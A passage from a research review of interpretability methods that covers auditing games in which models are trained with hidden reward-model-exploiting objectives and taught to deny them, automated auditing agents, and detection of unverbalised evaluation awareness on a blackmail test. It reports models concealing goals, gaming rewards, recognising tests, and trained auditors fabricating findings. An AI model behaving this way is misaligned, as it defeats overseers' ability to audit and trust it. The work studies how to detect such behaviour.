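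In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

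The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three white-box tools: SAEs, natural language autoencoders (which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6), or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models tested. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI or Google didn't change this.

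The tools changed individual predictions, but the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out. Some explanations can therefore be revealing even when the average effect is zero, as in the teacher's case, but a company using the tools wouldn't know which ones to believe. The outputs often mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

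This test is limited because anyone who can edit a prompt and rerun the model can see the result without needing an explanation to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues treat the test as a proxy for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised that it was being evaluated. Tools that fail the easier test are less likely to answer the harder questions, but they might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses.

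Karvonen and colleagues doubt this too. They looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Opus could guess each of the four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. If the guesses were fair, the tool's discoveries weren't very surprising. However, researchers had already published one of the four causes, that models plan their rhymes, so Opus may have read about it in training.

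### Predicting from what is inside

An explanation might be most useful when a model is given inputs unlike any that people have seen it handle. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could predict a model's behaviour on such inputs from its internal structure.

They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every string the models should accept had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and proper nesting, as in "(())". Every string they should reject had unequal numbers and bad nesting, so a model could classify all the strings correctly by checking either property. The two rules disagree only on unfamiliar strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but bad nesting.

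All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Using only those strings, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. They reasoned that a model with such a head was probably checking the nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head later rejected most of the badly nested strings. But about a third of those that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

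The researchers also tried predicting the rule without looking inside the models, using the number of layers and a few training settings. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, these settings scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. But the heads were more accurate on combinations of settings that the predictor had not seen, scoring 0.73 while the settings fell to 0.54.

Eighteen single-layer models also accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket, a rule nobody had expected. Li and colleagues found this by examining the models' answers. Looking for signs of nesting could have shown, at most, that these models would not check nesting.

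The heads sometimes predicted that a model would handle nesting well without helping it do so. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, models with one type of nesting head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Models with another type got better, so those heads had apparently been hurting performance. Li and colleagues compare this kind of evidence to genetics, where red hair can predict how someone responds to painkillers. In another 79 models that turned statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but disrupting the heads that produced the pattern made almost no difference.

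These predictions worked because the researchers could train many similar models and knew two of the possible rules beforehand. A company with one large model has neither advantage. The study shows that a model's internal structure can contain useful information about how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs, but it does not yet show that anyone can find that information in a model people use.

### When a gain misleads

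An explanation can improve predictions just by revealing the answer. LIME's explanations include the model's predicted output, so showing one alongside a test input would make the test trivial. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal explained different inputs from the ones they tested students on, and Arora and colleagues showed explanations only after people had guessed.

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained models to stand in for people and gave them explanations of the test inputs as well. They argue that these explanations couldn't leak the answer because they only pointed to parts of the input, but the choice of parts can carry information. If a method always highlighted the first word when a fact-checking model accepted a claim and the last word when it rejected one, a stand-in could learn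 that pattern and predict perfectly without learning anything about the model's reasons.

A simulatability gain also depends on the predictor, just as surprise depends on the audience. Hong and Roth's two judges show this, and Karvonen and colleagues found an even sharper difference when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described effects that often didn't exist.

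A true discovery about a model's mechanism may not improve people's predictions of what the model will do. Someone who learns how a language model adds 36 and 59 will still predict that it answers 95. The discovery might help people predict the model's answers to sums that the mechanism gets wrong, but a test with only easy sums would not show this.

Teachers who think the essay grader rewards length might predict its scores only slightly better after learning that it rewards paragraph breaks, because long essays usually have more breaks. The test would need some essays that don't follow this pattern, such as long ones with no breaks.

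### A study that would settle the question

No study has yet measured how much explanations of a modern language model help people predict its behaviour on inputs where it surprises them, while controlling for second guesses. Karvonen and colleagues have released thousands of unexpected behaviours with the measured effects of the edits, which would be good material for such a study. A new investigation costs only about $1 to $2.

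One group would first predict the effect of each edit, to establish which results were surprising. The researchers would then randomly assign new participants to three groups, and everyone would guess each effect twice. Before the second guess, one group would see the real explanation, another would see an equally fluent explanation from a model given only the input and output, and the third would see nothing new. The researchers would finalize the explanations before choosing the edits, so that nobody could tailor them to the test. They would report guesses that changed from wrong to right separately from those that changed from right to wrong, along with changes in confidence.

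Concentrating on surprising results would also reduce the number of predictions the study needs. Suppose people who see real explanations predict these results with 40% accuracy, and people who merely guess again reach 25%. About 150 independent predictions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting the teacher's overall improvement from 80% to 84% would take about 1,450 per group. Both sample sizes would need to be larger in practice, because predictions by the same person aren't independent.

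If real explanations helped people predict surprising inputs better than fluent substitutes did, without making many other predictions worse, people would have learned something about the model that they couldn't have learned from a plausible story. If the explanations only made people more confident, they would be doing harm. A fourth group could spend the same amount of time trying out the model themselves, since an explanation is hard to justify if people could learn more by using an available model. This standard may not be hard to beat, because the people in Arora and colleagues' study who had no explanations tried hundreds of inputs each and still predicted the models only slightly better than chance.

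## Can researchers find a behaviour that was hidden from them?

In a prediction test, people know which behaviour they have to predict. Someone who examines a new model before its release usually doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. Auditing games imitate this situation by having a red team plant a behaviour and a blue team look for it.

This kind of game tests whether a finding is both new and true, because the finding can surprise the blue team and the red team can check it against the answer it already knows. A blue team gets no credit for reporting something alarming but false.

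### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reported a game with four blue teams. The game depended on a weakness in how developers train chatbots. They often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would, but a chatbot can exploit errors in those scores.

The red team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 such errors, all invented and attributed to a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to any recipe that includes chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones it had only just read about in a news article. The red team concluded that it had learned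 a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. Marks and colleagues call this generalisation surprising, so the designers had learned something before any blue team started. In this game and the later ones with language models, the experimenters also trained their models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

To win, a blue team had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and list more than 90% of the behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, though one of them agreed not to use SAEs. The fourth team, of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only talk to the model.

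| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviour in conversation, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Hints from the model, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Never found it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

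The times show how long a team took to discover that the model knew about the fictional errors. The first three teams all discovered this by finding the invented documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the main training dataset.

A single researcher on Team 1 found the hidden behaviour. The researcher entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features became active. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one that responded to text about reward model errors, and the texts that activated it most revealed the behaviour.

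Team 2 began by listing the model's odd habits, such as recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer. It found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject, and found more clues by examining similar features. Finally, the team entered a list of the habits, and the feature for reward model errors was the eighth most active.

Team 3 had the model's weights but studied the model only by talking to it. The team wrote the opening words of the model's replies, let the model continue hundreds of times, and noticed repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study. It then found one of the documents by accident, through the name Carlos Mendoza, which the language model that wrote the documents often used and which had also turned up elsewhere in the data. Marks and colleagues believe that the team would have succeeded anyway, because it was about to search the data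 for "reward model".

Team 4 came close to finding the hidden behaviour. When it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model in each habit separately, and it identified fewer than 15% of the habits.

Surprising observations often led the teams astray. Two teams noticed that the model gave the year as 2025 and spent time investigating this, although it had nothing to do with the objective. Some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers that the model often added to its answers. The model added them only because it had learned that reward models give such details higher scores.

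### What the sparse autoencoders added

The fastest team used SAEs, but this is weaker evidence that SAEs helped than it seems. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs. One member, in New York, found the documents before most of the others, in California, had woken up, so the organisers split the team in two. The 1.5 hours is therefore the time of the fastest member of a larger group. The remaining members, who also had SAEs, took longer than the team without SAEs.

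Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler tool could have replaced the SAE. They used a small, separate language model to rank the training texts by how similar their meaning was to Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. This search doesn't use the model under investigation, so it can't reveal anything hidden inside it. The SAE feature may also have responded only to text about badly behaved AI.

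SAEs did better in further tests, working from some starting points where the search failed, such as a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe. Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the chatbot's turn in ordinary conversations. Of a million features, 83 were active on that marker more than 90% of the time, and two of these concerned reward model errors. But the people running these tests already knew the answer. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a blind investigator might not have thought of the same starting points, and they want more blind games before drawing conclusions about SAEs.

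*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. The replication didn't repeat the blind game, but it tested two ways of getting the model to reveal its secret: having it write the user's side of a conversation, and having it continue a description of a strangely behaved assistant. These had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts with the original model, but they almost never worked with the new one.

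An SAE gave a more promising result, even though nobody had trained it on the invented documents. One of its 20 most active features responded both when the model exploited a reward model error and when the model read about the fictional study. But in the original Llama model, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An investigator who relied on that usual meaning might well have ignored the feature, and the researchers say they don't know whether it would have helped a blind team.

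### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Four teams are too few to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which made thousands of investigations practical. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Each behaviour was planted in four copies, each trained in a different way. The agent investigated every copy 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. It could name up to ten suspected behaviours at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if another language model judged at least one of them to be right.

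The agent succeeded about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. It easily found behaviours such as flattery, which appear in nearly every answer, but often did not encounter those that appear only in particular circumstances.

The best tools were black-box and succeeded more than 50% of the time. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts that made the target write users' messages or continue plain text. One target gave only enthusiastic feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the tool had this target write users' messages, some began by saying the user was an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent these messages back to the target, saw the unusual praise and worked out the rule. Few people would have guessed this behaviour, and the agent found it without looking inside the model.

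These tools closely resemble the two techniques that failed on the recreated reward model game three months earlier, and both studies used Llama 3.3 70B. How well a tool works therefore depends heavily on how the experimenters trained the target. AuditBench found the same effect within a single study, where models that had learned their behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations, whichever tool the agent used.

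White-box tools gave mixed results and helped mainly with the easier models. Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, worked best. On one group of models, they beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. When the hidden behaviour was opposition to AI regulation, the agent found it 88% of the time with an oracle and never without one. SAEs helped less often but also worked on this behaviour. The agent saw that features for AI governance and regulation were unusually active even on general prompts, suspected that the model had opinions on the subject, and confirmed this by questioning it.

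Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Agents often failed even when it did. Some used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. Others followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour and took it for an incidental quirk. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found that the output of white-box tools included the right concepts but didn't improve predictions. A tool can therefore reveal a behaviour without its user recognising it, so researchers need to test tools together with the people or agents who will use them.

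### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, on the original reward model game. They again used an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the earlier game. In one version, the agent had no access to the training data. They also trained the autoencoder only on general text, without the invented documents, but they built it from a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on those documents.

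Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the training data found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools such as SAEs. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that linked the chocolate to known reward model errors.

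This improvement is important because real training data may never state a model's objective. But a 12% success rate is still low for an investigator who can't check the answer. If ten investigations were independent, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one was right, but the investigator would have to work out which one to believe. The autoencoder's descriptions also contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across several descriptions.

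The autoencoder also had some help in this test that a blind investigator might not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model errors. Autoencoders at a later layer described particular habits, but not the reward models behind them. The researchers also changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change seems fair, since such evidence can be as good as a document, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

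When agents did have training data, the result depended on which stages of training it came from. Agents with data from only the first stage, which included the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately, so the autoencoder added nothing. Agents that also had data from the later stages did worse, because they expected the problem to come from those stages and mostly searched there. The autoencoder improved their results. It seems to have been most useful when the evidence was missing or when the agents' expectations led them to look in the wrong place.

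Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They applied this method to three kinds of planted behaviour: emergent misalignment, backdoors (where a model behaves differently when its input contains a particular trigger) and subliminal learning (where a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output). The method needs no labelled examples or extra network like an SAE, but it does need an earlier version of the model without the behaviour. A developer will usually have one for problems that arise in fine-tuning, but not for those that arise in the first stage of training.

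### An older test with image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations of image classifiers reveal a flaw that users don't already suspect. The models and methods are now mainly of historical interest. But unlike the later games, the study included a comparison between people who knew what might be wrong and people who didn't.

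The researchers give the example of an engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images. The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, making them rely on one of three such cues: a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as flawed if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the cue. Normal models reassigned fewer than 10%, whichever cue was added.

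Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps show which parts of an image mattered most to the output. Concept tests measure how much the output depends on a concept the user has named. Influence rankings list the training images that most affected the output.

When the researchers knew the cue and chose images that contained it, heat maps usually highlighted the tag or the stripes but had trouble with the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag was only weak evidence that the model relied on it. An engineer who looked only at images without the tag would learn even less, since a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Concept tests produced fewer false alarms, but they could detect the tag only if someone had thought to test for it.

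Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". Some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue and others did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
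|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who hadn't been warned, and that only concept tests led those who had been warned to reject the flawed model. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, since even people who hadn't been warned rated the flawed model a point lower than the normal one if they saw heat maps or concept tests. The explanations may have made them hesitate, but a rating of 3 doesn't show that they had found the cue.

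*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation can reveal an unknown cue, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some methods may be effective. Like part of the study by Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of flawed and normal models. If the explanations differ, they contain some information about the flaw, but a user who has only the flawed model must still recognise it.

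Newer tools such as SAEs and natural language autoencoders can suggest concepts that the investigator hadn't thought of, whereas a concept test needs the user to supply them. Investigators in the newer games can also follow up a suspicion. The AuditBench agent that noticed features for AI regulation could ask the model about regulation, but participants in the 2022 study could only look at explanations and give a rating. Even so, some AuditBench agents had the evidence and failed to recognise it.

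### How much a win shows

Blue teams know that there is something to find, and Team 1's successful sentence took the phrase "potentially concerning" from the game's instructions. Real auditors also have to examine models that have nothing seriously wrong with them, and false alarms matter a great deal in those cases.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective. An auditor finds it in half of them, but also reports one in 10% of the 950 models that have none. That makes 25 correct reports and 95 false ones, so only about a fifth of the reports are true. AuditBench's success rate can't show this problem, because every model has a planted behaviour and an agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses alongside a right one. Allowing ten guesses is fair for comparing tools, since every agent gets them, but it makes the success rates higher than they would be if each agent could give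 only one answer.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that training AI agents to find planted behaviours can make false alarms a serious problem. When the researchers scored each investigation on its own, agents learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Comparing pairs of investigations gave better results, but the researchers also had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

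Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The reward model game was unusually easy in one way, because the training data stated the model's objective outright. A natural objective might develop from thousands of texts that never mention it, so a keyword search would find nothing. But the experimenters also trained the model to hide its objective, and many natural faults won't be hidden this way. A success rate from a game is therefore a poor estimate of how many natural problems the same tools would find.

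The success of black-box tools in AuditBench may not extend to other tasks. AuditBench's behaviours are patterns in what a model says, so talking to the model is a good way to find them. In the reward model game, investigators had to explain why the model had its odd habits, and the team that could only talk to it failed. Black-box tools may also become less effective as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The games with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 can't show how much this change matters, because both models are far less capable than current ones.

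As in other tests against known answers, the designers can plant only behaviours they have thought of, and here the investigators may have thought of them too. Flattery and self-promotion, for example, are well-known faults in chatbots, so an agent could include them among its ten guesses without learning anything about the model. Researchers could easily check for this by asking the agent for ten guesses before it has any contact with the model. If those guesses included the planted behaviour 20% of the time, much of the basic agent's 37% success rate could come from knowing common chatbot faults.

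## Findings about real models that nobody had planted

An auditor who finds a planted behaviour can check the answer with whoever planted it. Nobody can do this for an ordinary model, but a finding about one may be new to everybody. A few such findings have become famous as discoveries. To judge a finding of this kind, we need to know what people expected and whether they wrote it down, what the researchers found, how anyone checked it independently, and whether behavioural tests alone could have found it.

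### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line. The researchers say they had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. One of them, Joshua Batson, said the planning "blew me away".

But they said this after they knew the result, and they had published no forecast. Their statement also describes only their own surprise. One reader asked online how anyone could be surprised, since thinking ahead is obviously the best way to write a sentence. Without an earlier record, nobody can tell whether this reader would have predicted the result.

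Researchers have since looked for planning in other ways. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the original study qualitative and propose much simpler tests, which they apply to rhymes and question answering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The autoencoder's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. When they added it with enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

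The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also acknowledge that the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan.

A broader study, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), suggests that not all models plan this way. It tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But replacing those activations with others showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the originals. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three families plan the same way.

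Behavioural tests could have hinted at planning. If a model's second lines lead naturally to their last words, the model probably takes the ending into account before reaching it. But it would be hard to tell from the poems alone when the model chose the last word, or whether it relied on the activations that Ma and Rui tested.

### Chess concepts that people had not used

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any person. Schut and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether the best players could learn anything about chess from it.

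Bau Lab's *Week 10* course notes outline the researchers' method. They first looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated positions where a concept applied from positions where it didn't. They then trained a second program on positions that strongly expressed each concept, and kept the concept only if that program learned to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. They also checked the concepts against a large database of human games and discarded those that people already used. The remaining concepts included quiet moves that provoke a long-term weakness, and queen sacrifices in unexpected situations.

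Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that expressed the concepts, studied those positions with explanations, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions.

The database is more useful than anyone's memory of what they expected, because it records what strong players did. But it can't show whether players know an idea that rarely comes up, or have considered it and rejected it. The first test partly addresses this, since it shows what four of the world's best players would do before they saw the explanations.

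The improvement is weaker evidence. If the grandmasters had learned nothing, and each was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still have improved about 6% of the time. Practice would raise that chance, and the study had no comparison group that spent the same time on ordinary chess problems.

It is also unclear how much looking inside AlphaZero helped the researchers. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the players made better decisions and tried new moves more often. They may have learned this from the program's play, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove that AlphaGo was the cause. A fairer test of the chess method would select positions where AlphaZero's move differs from a strong player's, without using its activations,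 and give them to other grandmasters. If these grandmasters improved as much as the original group, AlphaZero's behaviour alone would have been enough to teach them.

### Recognising a name

When asked about unfamiliar people, language models sometimes invent facts and sometimes answer that they don't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (ICLR 2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used SAEs to look for what determines which response a model gives. They found features that were active when a model recognised a name, for example of an athlete or a film, and others that were active when it didn't.

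The researchers then changed these features while the model ran. Strengthening the feature for unknown names could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about people it recognized. Strengthening the one for known names could make it invent facts about people it didn't recognize, when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The researchers used existing SAEs for the base model, the version before chat training, so chat training had apparently reused a mechanism that was already there.

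Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for declining to answer were active by default and features for familiar names suppressed them. This is good support for the earlier finding because they studied another company's model with a different tool, although both tools belong to the same family of methods.

Ferrando and colleagues published no forecast with their result. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that language models can often estimate whether they know an answer, so an informed reader might well have expected some internal signal of this kind. The reuse of an older mechanism was probably less expected. Asking a chatbot about real and invented people would show that it treats them differently, but not which internal signal was responsible or that the signal existed before chatbot training.

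### Recognising a test without mentioning it

By 2026, researchers knew from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Claude models could recognise safety tests. They didn't know how often a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this in Claude Opus 4.6 but published no estimate of what people had expected.

In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model did not blackmail him or mention that the situation might be a test. But the autoencoder's description of the model's activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

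To count such cases, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had the autoencoder describe the activations at each one. They counted the response as aware if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. In 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. In seven of those ten, the model being evaluated never said it suspected a test.

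The researchers also checked 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and the method flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations. They treated 4% as the approximate noise level, but two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%. An evaluation only slightly above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary use. False alarms are also likely because a single description mentioning testing is enough for a response to count as aware. If one description in a thousand mentioned testing by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as aware.

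Since nobody can look up what the model believed, the researchers made three comparisons in which they knew which way the measure should move if it worked:

- It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use.
- It rose when they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it.
- It stayed the same or fell in all 11 evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to be more realistic, though several of these differences were small enough to be noise.

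The second comparison is the least convincing because the researchers added the vector to the activations fed into the autoencoder. The result could therefore show only that the autoencoder detects the vector, not what the model believes. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because they changed only the model's input.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 random tokens often fell outside the sentences where the model expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

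Behavioural testing might have found some of this too. An investigator could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation. The researchers think the autoencoder is better, because a model asked afterwards may work out the answer only then, or lie. Those reasons are sensible, but a direct comparison of the two methods would be more convincing.

In another experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but added a formula to its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one, so anyone could have discovered the formula's effect from behaviour alone by removing it. The autoencoder's description also included a suspicion that this was an alignment test. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model to match,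 it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the mouse experiment because the edit didn't include the answer they hoped for.

### Did researchers misread the evidence for superposition?

The most disputed recent discovery concerns individual neurons, which researchers had largely given up trying to interpret, partly because of two examples from the image model InceptionV1. In one, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the other, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs.

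They took this as evidence of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and later neurons separate them. Researchers would then also have to separate the concepts, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before they could study the network.

In his autumn 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that he and others misread both examples. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the essay, gives the details. The first neuron detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and V-shaped jets of water, and round shapes suppress it. The "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, as both dogs and cars can. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network uses the combination that was supposed to hide the car. This was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah published,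 and he never saw another.

He calls his alternative recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect more related things during training. One neuron detected "iy" at first, then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think that it combined two unrelated things.

Leiphone also describes a test of the two explanations. Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons were still easy to interpret but covered broader categories. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, the ten should have become mixtures that were hard to interpret, so the result counts against superposition in that layer. It can't show what happens in a large language model.

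For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

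These figures depend on what counts as one job and which activations are too weak to count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if only strong activations count, but perhaps several if weak ones count too. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the percentages as precise. He estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations count.

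Another problem is that people are good at finding connections between things once they have seen them together. Adler could explain any child's behaviour after hearing about it, and an ingenious researcher may be able to link almost any two things that activate a neuron. Researchers could test for this by making sets of examples that mix activations from different neurons, then asking judges who don't know which sets are real to find a common theme in each. If the judges found one in most of the mixed sets too, the 90% figure would mean little.

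### Testing whether neurons are legible

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study co-written by Cammarata, tests descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions, instead of relying only on whether the examples seem related. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small networks, or experts. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict which passages would activate the neuron. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. This is a fairly easy test, since a random passage rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject, such as Colorado.

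A harder test was to predict a neuron's activations token by token. The researchers switched a neuron off, which worsened the model's text predictions, then replaced its strong activations with simulated ones based on the description. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, since setting the weakest 92.2% to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons do several unrelated things.

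inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. The share usually fell as models got bigger, but the number rose. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, they had left untouched one expert that every token uses. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

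This doesn't show that the neurons are hard to read. But even if each had a clear description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to explain a single token, so a network can have legible parts and still be very hard to understand. inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% claim itself.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support from outside Goodfire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't rule out a neuron having different functions at different times, which is also part of what people mean by a confusing neuron.

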